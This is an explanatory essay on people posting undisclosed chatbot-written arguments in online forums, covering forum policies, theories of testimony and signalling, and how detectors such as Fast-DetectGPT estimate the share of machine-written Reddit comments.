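# Undisclosed AI-Generated Arguments in Online Debate and Their Epistemic Costs

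## What counts as an undisclosed AI argument

An undisclosed AI argument is a contribution to a debate that someone posts as their own although its wording or reasoning came largely from a language model. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on large amounts of text and writes new text in reply to a request. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, anyone with a browser has been able to produce a fluent comment on almost any subject in seconds, and several discussion forums have written rules about the practice. These rules differ considerably, partly because the practice takes very different forms.

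Suppose Ines, a shopkeeper, writes four paragraphs on her town's online forum against closing the high street to cars. Rob, who favours the closure, reads only her first line, copies the whole comment into a chatbot and asks for a reply showing that she is wrong. The chatbot writes three paragraphs, granting her point about deliveries and then claiming that shopper numbers in comparable towns recovered within a year. Rob cuts the opening pleasantry, changes one word and posts the rest under his own name. Ines spends half an hour on an answer, in which she asks which towns he means. Rob pastes that into the chatbot too. Two hundred people read the thread without commenting, and a few of them vote.

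Rob's comment is an undisclosed AI argument because a chatbot wrote it and he didn't tell readers. Adding a line to say so would have been disclosure. If he had written the paragraphs himself and had the chatbot smooth them, the comment would be AI-assisted text, a wider term for anything that a person and a language model both shaped. Rob may have left out the disclosure because he expected a disclosure penalty, the drop in trust or rating that a text or its author suffers when the author declares AI use. Readers also form an impression of Rob from the comment, perhaps as calmer and better informed than he is. A distortion is a systematic difference between the impression readers get of writers from AI-assisted text and the one they get from the writers' own text.

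If Ines now says in public that a machine wrote Rob's comment, she is making an AI accusation, whether or not she is right. She might first try a detector, software that estimates from statistical features how likely a text is to be machine-written. A false positive occurs when a detector or a reader mistakes a human-written text for a machine-written one. How far she can trust a flag depends on the base rate, the share of all texts in a setting that are machine-written. If 20 of the forum's 1,000 comments are machine-written, and a detector catches 18 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest, it flags about 38 comments, of which about 20 are human-written. An epistemic cost is a loss in people's ability to form true and well-supported beliefs, or to know whom and what to trust. In this thread, two hundred readers may now believe a claim about shoppers that nobody there has checked.

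### From spell-check to an account with nobody behind it

At the mild end, a poster asks a chatbot to correct spelling and grammar, which misleads readers about little more than how cleanly the poster writes. Tremlett and Francis (2026) recommend this to non-native speakers in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, which covers a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, is stricter. Its guidelines prohibit "AI-edited comments" as well as generated ones, which, read literally, includes a comment in which AI corrected only a comma.

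When a language model rewrites a finished draft, the reader is wrong about who chose the wording. The rewriting also tends to change the ideas. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the 2026 post that sets the rules for LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, warns that chatbot editing often adds qualifiers and swaps vocabulary in ways that alter the meaning, and that writers overlook the changes because it is hard to keep paying attention to such prose. The warning is based on the moderators' experience, not on measurement. Still, a reader could take "may contribute to" as the poster's considered degree of confidence when it is only a qualifier that the language model routinely adds.

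Expanding bullet points goes further, because the poster no longer supplies the steps between the points. Rob might have typed "night deliveries, other towns fine, car park close by" and received an essay. The reader would credit him with the reasoning that connects these points. Tremlett and Francis describe posts that look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas and a lot of padding. They do not object to co-writing as such. One use they recommend is for an author to go back and forth with a chatbot between spoken notes, bullet points and essay until the piece is good. A reader cannot tell from the finished text how much rethinking happened along the way.

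A poster can also give the chatbot only a position and have it write the argument. The reader is then wrong about what the poster knows. Rob does want the street closed, but he has never seen evidence about shoppers elsewhere, and the reasons in the comment are not the ones that persuaded him. If someone asks him a follow-up question, he can only answer by asking the chatbot again.

Rob answered an opponent whose comment he had not read, which misleads the reader about what he believes. Ines thinks she has persuaded him about deliveries, but he does not know that he conceded the point. Tremlett and Francis list a similar case among discouraged uses, in which a user feeds popular posts into a chatbot and asks for thoughtful replies in order to build a reputation. They would ban that user for spam.

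In the most automated case, software reads the thread, generates the reply and posts it with no person involved. The reader then wrongly assumes that there is someone behind the comment who could believe it. The accounts in the covert University of Zurich experiment on Reddit, which CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025) made public, came close to this, though the researchers said they had reviewed each comment by hand.

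Posters commonly ask a chatbot for arguments and then write them up unaided, a use that fits nowhere on this line. LessWrong's policy does not count the result as machine output unless the poster borrows the chatbot's phrasing. One commenter under *New LessWrong Editor!* objected that they care more about whether a machine supplied the facts and arguments than about who chose the words. In a similar dispute under the EA Forum policy, Brad West argued that someone who repeats a chatbot's faulty research in their own words may do worse than someone who has a chatbot phrase reasoning they have checked. Nick Laing replied that readers can judge an argument's quality for themselves but cannot tell whose words they are reading, and that he wants to talk to the person whose name is on the post. The definition used here includes borrowed reasoning as well as borrowed wording. Detectors can only examine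 wording, so counts will miss a good part of what the definition covers.

### Chatbots in plain sight

A commenter who writes that they asked Gemini, then pastes its answer, leaves the reader with none of these false beliefs, but people still object. In *Ask HN*, a December 2025 thread on whether Hacker News should forbid such replies, the opening complaint was that long generated texts get in the way of reading real people. Some platforms let users summon a chatbot into a thread, where it answers under its own name. A commenter in *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, a Hacker News thread posted by usefulposter, wanted the site to copy a Reddit forum whose official bot summarises the discussion as it grows.

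Collins (2026), in *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, distinguishes whether something is authentic from whether anyone is being deceptive about it, two questions that these complaints often conflate. Most people would consider a labelled chatbot answer inauthentic but not deceptive, whereas Rob's comment is both inauthentic and deceptive. A label therefore removes the deception but doesn't reduce the clutter. LessWrong's earlier rules, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), dealt with clutter separately by letting authors share a chatbot transcript of any quality if they labelled it, put it in a collapsible section, and wrote a post that made sense without it.

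### Why "AI-generated" has no sharp boundary

Researchers who build and test detectors disagree about what counts as LLM-generated text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) lists three published definitions. One covers any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a spell-checked comment. Another covers the output of a neural language model. The third requires content to be cohesive, grammatical and pertinent, which would arguably exclude a rambling chatbot answer.

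In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature, found five meanings of "AI-generated", and added two. Some of the seven depend on where the words came from, and apply to the whole document, to each sentence, or to passages between a fixed number of switches from human to machine. Others add a policy, so that a machine-written sentence counts only if the request behind it went beyond, for example, language polishing, or only if it carries a key idea. The remaining two compare the text with human writing in general or with the particular author's writing, regardless of where the words came from. The same comment can therefore count as AI-generated under one meaning but not another.

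Even the simplest meaning needs a number. Dycke and colleagues define the AI ratio of a text as

AI ratio = machine-written tokens ÷ all tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one, and they call the text AI-generated if the ratio reaches a threshold, τ. Say 120 of the 200 words in a comment came from a chatbot. The ratio is 0.6, which makes the comment AI-generated at τ = 0.5 and human at τ = 0.7.

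The choice of τ matters mainly because people mix their own writing with a chatbot's. To study this mixing, Dycke and colleagues had 99 people write short texts in an editor that logged every keystroke and every request to a language model. In the 362 texts they kept, machine-written tokens made up 51% on average, and each text switched between human and machine writing about 23 times. The 51% average includes 95 texts written with the model switched off, so the share in the co-written texts was higher. The participants were recruited to write and had a model built into the editor, whereas someone arguing in a forum may well paste in a chatbot's output without editing it. But when people do write as the participants did, human and machine words alternate throughout the text, and whether it counts as AI-generated can depend on the choice of τ.

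The team then scored one detection method on several collections of text while moving τ between 0.1 and 0.5, the range they consider usual. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many machine texts a method catches with how many of its flags are right, shifted by at least 0.07 on every collection and by as much as 0.8 on one. The texts and the method stayed the same throughout. False positives move in the same way. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged 34% of human sentences when "AI" meant that most of a sentence's words were the machine's. When the definition excused polishing, so that polished sentences joined the human side, the figure was 60%. (The study counted every verdict short of "human" as AI, which pushes both figures up.)

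AI editing changes a comment's style in a different way from AI generation, not just to a lesser degree. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared 45,000 human and generated texts with about 273,000 edited ones, some of them from Reddit. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text, by two standard deviations, and higher entropy, meaning that its word use was more evenly spread. Editing raised variety only slightly and lowered entropy. Measures of style could distinguish edited text from generated text but were much worse at distinguishing it from human text. Neural detectors built to find editing did better.

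A sliding scale of AI involvement has limited use because it doesn't show which part of a comment AI changed. *MixDetect* (2026) scores AI editing as scope multiplied by intensity, roughly how much of the text was edited and how heavily. A comment with a quarter of its words heavily reworked (0.25 × 0.8) and one with light changes nearly everywhere (0.8 × 0.25) both score 0.2, even though the heavily reworked quarter might be the whole argument.

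Moderators have run into the same trouble. dang, a Hacker News moderator, called the matter "a pretty fuzzy area" in 2025. LessWrong's rules depend on whether a chatbot "substantially" edited a text, a word its policy explains with "We'll know it when we see it." Neel Nanda, who dictates drafts, has Gemini write them up in his style and then edits the result, asked whether he had to label whole posts as machine output. The rule as written seemed to require it, but the site's team looked at his posts, which its detector had scored at zero, and said he didn't have to. The EA Forum has used four labels since July 2026, ranging from no AI writing to almost entirely AI-written, and its moderators set the boundaries expecting to miss some posts with a little AI writing.

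A finding that a tenth of a forum's comments are AI-generated means that a tenth scored above the threshold the researchers chose, under the definition they used. Surveys with different thresholds cannot be compared. An increase measured with the same tool at the same setting is better evidence than the starting level. A tool trained on wholly AI-generated text probably misses many comments that people wrote themselves and then polished with AI.

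### Who is affected, and where

Rob knows what the chatbot contributed to his post, or could find out by looking. His opponent has spent half an hour answering it without knowing. The people who read and perhaps vote without commenting can far outnumber them both, and they rarely ask for a source. LessWrong's stated worry that hidden authorship misinforms readers about the poster's beliefs applies to both the opponent and this audience.

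Much of the evidence comes from a few forums, including Hacker News, where users submit links and comment on them. According to its FAQ, the site basically ranks stories and comments by dividing their points by a power of the time since submission, with adjustments for user flags, overheated threads and moderators' decisions. A user's karma is roughly their upvotes minus their downvotes, and high karma does not raise a post's rank. Points therefore measure approval, and the site does not record whether anyone changed their mind.

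The Reddit forum r/changemyview (CMV), founded in 2013, records which comments change people's views. A user, called the original poster, states an opinion and invites others to argue against it. Under the rules described in *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), the original poster must explain the view in at least 500 characters and engage with challengers promptly. If the poster's view changes, they reply to the responsible comment with a delta (∆) and explain why and how. Software called DeltaBot confirms the delta and keeps a leaderboard. Other readers can award deltas too, as The Next Web (2019) reported, although Tan and colleagues counted only those from original posters. The moderators forbid undisclosed AI content and call the forum "a decidedly human space".

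Researchers like deltas because the person whose view was challenged awards them publicly to a particular comment. But deltas are a coarse measure. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals, modified positions and concessions of a good point, all of which can earn a delta, and cautions that deltas almost certainly miss smaller shifts. Deltas also depend on more than the argument. Tan and colleagues found that in threads with at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth, and that replying early was an advantage even among first-time challengers. A chatbot can draft a reply within seconds of a post going up, so a high delta count for machine-written comments could partly reflect their speed.

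## Why hidden authorship could harm a debate, and the case that it does not

Rob's claim that shopper numbers recovered within a year is true or false no matter who typed it. People who write with chatbots often defend the practice by saying that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on its author. midtermist12 made this case on the EA Forum, in *midtermist12's quick takes*, after using chatbots to develop, draft and revise an earlier post and finding that readers commented more on its AI flavour than on its ideas. midtermist12 accepted that readers short of time may skip whatever looks machine-written, but called it "essentially pure prejudice" to finish a piece and then mark it down for its origin.

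One commenter replied that it is far from obvious which of two cases chatbot authorship resembles. The first is an essay set in Comic Sans, a font that serious people tend to avoid. The font may make the essay look unpromising, but someone who has read the essay has no further reason to hold the font against it. The second is a paper by a researcher known to have faked data. Even a careful reader should stay more doubtful of that paper than of the same paper by someone else, because reading it does not show how the researcher got the data.

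Whether hidden authorship does harm probably depends on what the comment contains. A reader of TsviBT's LessWrong essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* imagined two extremes: a post giving a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous conjecture in number theory, which anyone can easily verify, and a post collecting Vietnam veterans' first-hand accounts of human rights abuses. The number would be just as valuable if a language model had produced it, but the veterans' accounts would be worthless. Rob's comment has a little of both kinds of material. Readers can judge for themselves whether shops could take deliveries at night, but hardly any will look up what happened to shopper numbers in other towns. Four arguments for caring about authorship all concern claims like the one about shopper numbers, which readers accept or reject without checking.

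### Vouching for a claim

According to assurance accounts of testimony (what people learn by being told), a speaker who tells someone something gives them a special kind of reason to believe it. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that this reason comes from the speaker explicitly taking responsibility for the truth of the statement. Petroff, in *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, recounts Moran's example from the film *Blow-Up*, in which a photographer finds that a picture he took in a park shows a corpse. The photograph is evidence of a death whatever he believed or intended when he took it. If he had drawn a sketch instead, a friend looking at it would have to rely on him, and Moran thinks telling works the same way.

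*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman 2005) describes what speakers and listeners owe each other. Someone who tells a stranger that it is noon invites his trust, and may feel slighted if he ignores her for no reason. She also takes on an obligation to give him a reason if anybody challenges his new belief. If she has none, she has misled him as well as failed to support what she said. *Assurance views of testimony*, Nickel's survey of such theories, explains how this obligation could make testimony more reliable. Speakers try to say only what they can justify because they know listeners can return with questions. Listeners know this too, which gives them some ground for belief.

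In Rob's case this mechanism fails at the first step. He had no idea whether his claim about shoppers was weak, so he didn't hold it back. When Ines asks which towns he means, he owes her a reason and has to get one from the chatbot. If it comes up with real towns and real figures, he has given her that reason late. If it doesn't, his comment is closer to a machine's output than to a person's word. Such output can still be good evidence to someone who knows which chatbot produced it and how often that chatbot is right about such things. Ines doesn't know that the comment came from a chatbot, so she trusts it as she would trust a neighbour who had looked into the matter.

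*AI assertion*, a philosophy article, argues that nothing can make an assertion unless those it deals with can impose sanctions on it. By that standard, the chatbot can hardly vouch for what it writes on a town forum, because users cannot sanction a chatbot they do not know is there. Another proposal treats the machine as a proxy for a person who has endorsed its output wholesale. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that ordinary conversations with a chatbot offer no clear candidate for that person, but Rob's thread does, since he posted the text under his own name. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits traces of the testimony in its training text but not the standing of someone who testifies, and that review and correction may become possible once a person takes up the output. This fits Rob's case rather well, since he could have reviewed the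 text and was at fault for not doing so.

The comparison with speechwriters also helps here, since audiences accept that politicians read out words other people wrote. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares people who direct a language model to the senior authors of scientific papers, who may have written little of the text. One commenter under TsviBT's essay noted that passing off a ghostwriter's expansion of a rough draft as one's own would raise nearly the same objections, and that this never became a problem because ghostwriters cost so much more than chatbots.

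Assurance accounts can explain why the speechwriter is harmless. The politician adopts the speech, answers questions about it and bears the consequences of its mistakes, and the audience knows that speechwriters exist. A poster who has read the chatbot's draft, checked it and can defend it is in much the same position, except that readers may not expect the help. They will expect it if the habit becomes common enough. The analogy therefore applies to a good deal of hidden chatbot use, but not to Rob, who cannot answer for what he posted. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who opposes AI-written philosophy, seems to draw a similar line. A commenter on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) described the target as papers that a human has merely "nodded-through", and Schwitzgebel has denied that he rejects all use of language models in writing.

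TsviBT would allow less, arguing that posters who haven't investigated a surprising claim in chatbot text don't know enough to publish it, and that those who have investigated it could write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, TsviBT sees little point in posting it. The argument about posters who have investigated is doubtful, because people who have checked a claim thoroughly cannot always write it up well.

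A more serious problem for the whole argument is that a guarantee doesn't make a claim likely to be true. Nickel reports this as a persistent objection to assurance accounts: a speaker may sincerely take responsibility for something false. The chatbot may well draw on more information about town centres than Rob has, and its case may be better than any he could have made. If so, Ines would form more accurate beliefs by trusting the pasted comment than by trusting one that Rob wrote from memory and took responsibility for.

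It is also unclear how much of an online debate consists of assurances. Krista Lawlor, whose work Nickel discusses, distinguishes assurances, which are meant to settle a question at least for now, from mere assertions, whose speakers expect disagreement. Her example of a mere assertion is a committee chair declaring that a stimulus package will reduce unemployment, the kind of claim people make in political threads. If Rob's posts were mere assertions, everyone knew he was arguing and nobody was entitled to take his word for anything. That seems right for his opinion of the closure but not for his claim that other towns recovered, which he presented as fact.

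Most readers of the thread never speak to Rob, and philosophers disagree about what he owes them. Some hold that only the person addressed may demand a speaker's reasons, while others, including Lawlor, give bystanders the same right. The dispute matters less on a public forum than in a café, because a forum comment is arguably addressed to everyone who opens the page.

The testimony argument shows harm only if posters who paste chatbot text are less able to defend it than posters who write their own, and if readers rely on their word. People bluffed in arguments long before chatbots, but a participant in *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, a technical debate among developers of the Swift programming language, suggested why the problem might get worse. Most people, the participant argued, see bluffing as a form of lying and fear for their reputation if caught, but it is psychologically much easier to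 leave a convincing sentence in a chatbot's draft than to invent one. This is one programmer's observation, though researchers could test it by asking posters follow-up questions without a chatbot to consult.

### Fluent writing as a sign of knowledge

Readers also judge people they know nothing about, partly by how well their comments are written. Economists would call the quality of the writing a signal. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can learn anything from applicants' education when they cannot observe ability before hiring. Spence reserved the word signal for features, such as education, that applicants can change by spending money, time or mental effort. Employers can use a signal to tell good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones need to spend less to acquire it. Otherwise everyone invests in it equally and employers learn nothing.

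In Spence's own example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. An amount y of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − y\*, which means y\* is above 1. The more productive workers get y\* of education if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means y\* is below 2. If y\* is between 1 and 2, the employer can tell the two groups apart perfectly by their education, although the education in this example teaches them nothing useful.

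The same reasoning applies to a comment section. Let c be what it costs someone to write a good comment and b the benefit of having written one, in credit or influence. Good writing separates informed from uninformed writers if

c(informed) < b < c(uninformed)

Suppose a good comment is worth 5 units to whoever writes it, and that writing it takes 2 units of effort for an informed writer and 8 for an uninformed one, who would have to read up on the subject first. The informed writer has a net gain of 3 and writes the comment, while the uninformed writer would lose 3 and doesn't. Anyone who sees a good comment can then infer that its author knows the subject.

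If a chatbot cuts the effort of writing a fluent comment to 1 for both informed and uninformed writers, a benefit of 5 leaves each of them 4 ahead, so both post. If 30 of every 100 potential posters are informed, the chance that a fluent comment comes from an informed writer falls from 100% to 30%. Readers could have guessed that figure without seeing the comment, so fluency no longer carries information. Changing the benefit, b, can't repair this, because b would have to lie between the two groups' levels of effort, which are now equal. Less effort alone would not cause the problem. If the effort had fallen to 1 for informed writers and 6 for uninformed ones, a benefit of 5 would still separate the two groups.

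Something similar has happened on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs and attach a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely each proposal for a coding job responded to the advertisement. Before chatbots became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved its writer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was a useful signal because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After chatbots became common, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted completion. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

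Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site around April 2023, when it gave some members a tool that generates cover letters. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained most from it. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters were AI-generated, so workers who still tailored their own got less credit for it. Employers turned instead to workers' track records on the site, which Cui and colleagues warn may favour established workers over newcomers. Forum readers who have stopped trusting good prose could likewise end up listening mainly to members they already know.

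These results may not carry over to online debate. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, though they call that result preliminary. Employers also learn how good their hires are, and Spence's model depends on this feedback to correct their beliefs. Forum readers seldom discover whether a commenter knew the subject, so they may keep rewarding fluency long after it has stopped indicating knowledge. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), which applies Spence's theory to everyday messages, reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their writing, despite the spread of generative AI. If readers later catch on, the loss shifts to honest writers, and *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) links that stage to a growing habit of publicly accusing people of using AI.

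The signalling argument needs evidence that the quality of a comment once tracked its author's knowledge and now does so less. The first part is not obvious, because some people write well about things they do not understand, and a good comment never took them as much effort as the argument assumes. Even among the freelancers, Galdin and Silbert estimate the correlation between signal and ability at 0.55, so many able workers wrote poor proposals.

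One reply is that AI gives some of those writers access to debate. midtermist12's post mentions an expert who needs help structuring an argument, a non-native English speaker, and a parent with thirty minutes to spare, and the same could hold for someone whose disability makes writing slow or painful. Writing is difficult for such people for reasons unrelated to what they know. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, recognised this problem in job markets, where talented people with high signalling costs can lose a great deal when employers go by the signal. Such writers may also face prejudice. Petroff describes a student who hears a woman's criticism of an article as confusion about it, because he doesn't expect women to be perceptive. Readers could easily make the same mistake about someone whose English is halting.

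Suppose that 10 of the 30 informed people in the example write English with difficulty, so that posting takes them 8 units of effort. Without chatbots, the other 20 post and those 10 stay silent. Once a chatbot has cut everyone's effort to 1, the 10 join in, but so do the 70 who know nothing about the subject. The forum then contains somewhat more knowledge, but readers can no longer assume that someone who posts is informed.

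A tool that helps only with language might reduce the effort of writing to 2 for all 30 informed people but leave it at 6 for the uninformed, who would still have to find something to say. With a benefit of 5, all the informed people would write and the others would stay out, which is better than either earlier outcome. The access reply is therefore a strong case for using a chatbot to correct or translate, and a much weaker one for having it supply the reasons. But the same chatbot does both, and readers can't tell from the finished comment which kind of help the writer used.

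### The time it takes to check

midtermist12 gave some ground at the end of the thread, remarking that when writing took effort, people who wasted their readers' time at least had to waste their own. This restraint was weak even before chatbots. In January 2013 Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, formulated what people now call Brandolini's law or, as in the title of a 2019 blog post, the *bullshit asymmetry principle*. It holds that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, roughly ten times as much. Brandolini had just read a book on the psychology of judgement and then watched two Italian public figures attack each other on television. The newsletter *Brandolini's Law* points out that this is a general observation and not an empirical fact, and prefers the safer statement that refuting often takes more energy than creating.

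Chatbots could raise the ratio of checking time to writing time. Suppose Rob's comment contains four factual claims and Ines needs ten minutes to check each one. If Rob writes the comment himself in 20 minutes, she needs twice as long to check it. If he pastes it from a chatbot in one minute, she needs 40 times as long. In an hour, Rob can write three comments containing 12 claims, and Ines can check six of those claims, or half. If he spends the hour pasting, he can post 60 comments containing 240 claims, of which she can check 2.5% in an hour. Twenty people who each spent three minutes pasting comments about one high street would leave her with the same amount of work, even though nobody would post 60 comments about it alone.

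Ines has a chatbot too. If it cuts checking to two minutes a claim, she can check 30 claims in her hour, or one in eight. That is much better than 2.5% but still worse than before, and the comparison depends on whether checking has sped up as much as writing. It probably has for some claims, since a chatbot that can search the web may find a published figure almost at once. It helps less with a claim that rests on a poster's own experience, or one so vague that nobody can say what would refute it.

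Ines doesn't have to check everything, either. She can ask for a source in a few seconds, which leaves the work to the person who made the claim. TsviBT goes further, holding that readers need not respond to text that isn't anyone's testimony. But readers can only apply that rule to comments they recognise as AI-written, which is one reason hidden authorship does harm that a labelled chatbot answer would not. One good refutation can also serve everyone. If two hundred people read hers, her 40 minutes of work come to 12 seconds per reader. She still has to do all that work herself, though, and most of the two hundred may have left before she replies.

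The advice to judge a comment on its merits is easy to follow when the merits are easy to see, as with the 2,000-digit number. For ordinary comments, though, people use quick tests to decide what deserves a closer look. A critic in midtermist12's thread listed some of them, including checks for bad spelling, poor flow and passages that don't hang together, and argued that chatbots help writers avoid these faults without giving them better ideas. Readers then take longer to recognise a bad comment. Stricter standards for suspected AI text would be a reasonable response to that extra time and need not express prejudice about who is allowed to argue.

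We do not know how many of the unchecked claims are false. Suppose that a quarter of the claims Rob writes from memory are wrong, against a twentieth of the chatbot's. (These rates, like the times above, are invented for illustration.) He then posts three false claims an hour by hand and twelve by pasting. Someone who reads a single comment is better off with the chatbot's, but the forum as a whole carries four times as many errors and is less likely to catch any given one. The accuracy of individual chatbot comments therefore does not show that the thread is better off. The argument from unequal effort needs figures for volume as well as accuracy, and evidence that readers check less when there is more to read.

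### A hundred comments with one source

Many readers form a view without checking any claim, relying instead on the fact that many people, apparently strangers to one another, have reached the same conclusion. This is sensible if those people reached it separately. In an example from TsviBT's essay, David thinks of shunning Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their stories from Eve, David has one witness but believes he has two. Posters who consult the same chatbot, or different chatbots trained on much the same text, may likewise be repeating a shared source without knowing it.

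Statisticians have a standard formula for how much such overlap costs. Treat each opinion as an estimate of some quantity, for instance the change in shopper numbers after a closure. Say that every estimate has the same error variance σ², the average squared size of its error around a correct mean, and that the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of r. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

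σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m fully independent estimates would have an error variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 comments and r = 0.3, m is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3. However many comments are added, m cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, which here is 3.3, so a reader would learn about as much from a hundred such comments as from ten thousand.

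The correlation in the formula is between errors, so agreement harms the average when people share a mistake, but not when they have all seen the same truth. A chatbot's mistakes could be shared by all its users. But r was never zero, because townspeople read the same local paper and listen to the same shopkeepers. If r was already 0.1, a hundred comments were worth about 9 independent ones, so a rise to 0.3 would mean a fall from 9 to 3 rather than from 100 to 3.

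Better individual opinions could make up for that fall. If each handwritten opinion has an error variance of 100 and r = 0.1, the average of a hundred of them has an error variance of 10.9. The average of a hundred chatbot-assisted opinions with r = 0.3 is equally accurate if their individual error variance is about 35, and more accurate if it is lower. So if a chatbot removes about two-thirds of the individual error variance, the crowd's average is no worse, even though the crowd is less diverse. Whether it does will depend on the subject. It seems plausible for published statistics, but much less so for what it is like to run a shop on that particular street, where Ines has years of experience that the chatbot lacks.

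Even when the average view in a debate is right, a reader who sees a hundred agreeing comments, and doesn't know that most came from the same few chatbots, will be more confident than the evidence allows. Disclosure would help by letting readers discount the repetition, which accuracy alone cannot do.

Deliberation also differs from a poll. Repeating a sound argument a hundred times doesn't change how sound it is, so a participant who weighs reasons without counting supporters has no use for m. That participant could still lose unusual objections that only a person with odd experience or stubborn habits of thought would have raised. TsviBT complains that chatbot text stays close to what others have already written. If chatbots make the arguments in a thread more alike, such objections would be lost however good each argument was. Finding out whether they do requires comparing what people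 write with and without chatbots. Estimating r in a real forum is a separate problem. Researchers would need many people's answers to questions whose correct answers are known, and they would need to know which of those people had asked a chatbot.

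## How much AI-written argument real forums contain

Forums don't record which posters use a chatbot to write their comments, so researchers estimate how common this is by running comments through a detector and counting the ones it flags. The count depends on how the detector works, the threshold they choose, and which comments they exclude as too short.

### How a statistical detector scores a comment

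*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) introduced the detector used in the largest count of Reddit comments. It relies on machines being more consistent than people in choosing words to which a language model assigns high probability.

The detector first runs the text through a small language model, which need not be the one that wrote it. At each point, the small model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. *Glimpse* (2024), which adapts the method to commercial models, gives the example of a text that begins with "President", where the next word is "Joe" with a probability of 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11. The detector takes the logarithm of the probability of the word that actually follows. It then subtracts the average logarithm it would expect if the small model had drawn the word at random from its own probabilities. It adds up these differences over the whole text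 and divides by their expected spread:

score = (Σ log p(actual word) − Σ expected log p) ÷ √(Σ variance of log p)

Suppose a writer always chooses among three words, one with a probability of 0.5 and two with 0.25. A person who picks the likeliest word half the time scores 0 on average. A chatbot that picks it 60% of the time averages 0.2 × √n on a text of n words, which is 1 for 25 words, 2 for 100 and 4 for 400. Human scores have a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags about 1% of human comments. It catches about 96% of the chatbot's 400-word comments, 37% of its 100-word comments and 9% of its 25-word comments.

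Real texts show a similar decline. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that Fast-DetectGPT, when set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, caught 32% of AI texts that were only 50 words long, down from 72%. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) adds that scores for human texts vary more as the texts get shorter, so a threshold chosen on long texts can wrongly flag many more short ones. Researchers therefore set a minimum length, which makes detection more reliable but excludes most of what people post.

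Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more machine-written comments through. If s is the true share of machine-written comments, c the proportion of them that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate, then

share flagged = s × c + (1 − s) × f

Suppose a detector flags 1.3% of a forum's comments. If it catches 30% of machine-written comments and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones, the true share of machine-written comments is about 4%. If it catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%, the true share is about 0.4%. Researchers can estimate the rate of wrong flags by running the detector on comments from before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone could have used AI to write them.

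### Nine million long comments on Reddit

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined 38 million comments posted in 51 large Reddit communities from January 2022 to December 2024. It kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, very roughly 170 words, which left 9.03 million, or just under a quarter. It flagged a comment only if Fast-DetectGPT estimated at least a 0.99 probability that it was machine-written. Lowering that threshold to 0.95 doubled the estimate of how much was machine-written.

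The five discussion communities that La Cava and colleagues studied, which include r/politics and r/changemyview, had the lowest monthly peaks. The highest of these was 1.28% of long comments, in r/politics in September 2023. Peaks elsewhere reached 6.33% in r/askscience, 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice and 8.46% in r/teenagers. The researchers suggest that people who come to argue want to express their views in their own words.

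Over the whole three years, though, discussion communities look less unusual. They supplied 16% of the comments analysed and 21% of those flagged, while social-support communities supplied half of the comments and only 27% of those flagged. The detector was more than twice as likely to flag a long comment in a discussion forum as one in a support forum, even though no single month in the discussion forums stood out. Opening posts in discussion communities were also flagged at higher rates than comments. In r/changemyview, the flagged share peaked at 3.45% in the third quarter of 2024.

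All the flagged comments came from about 2% of active users, and after the first wave of adoption the detector flagged roughly a fifth of what these users wrote. This could be because a few people rely on chatbots habitually. False positives could also produce this pattern, because a detector that misclassifies someone's style as machine-written will keep flagging that person.

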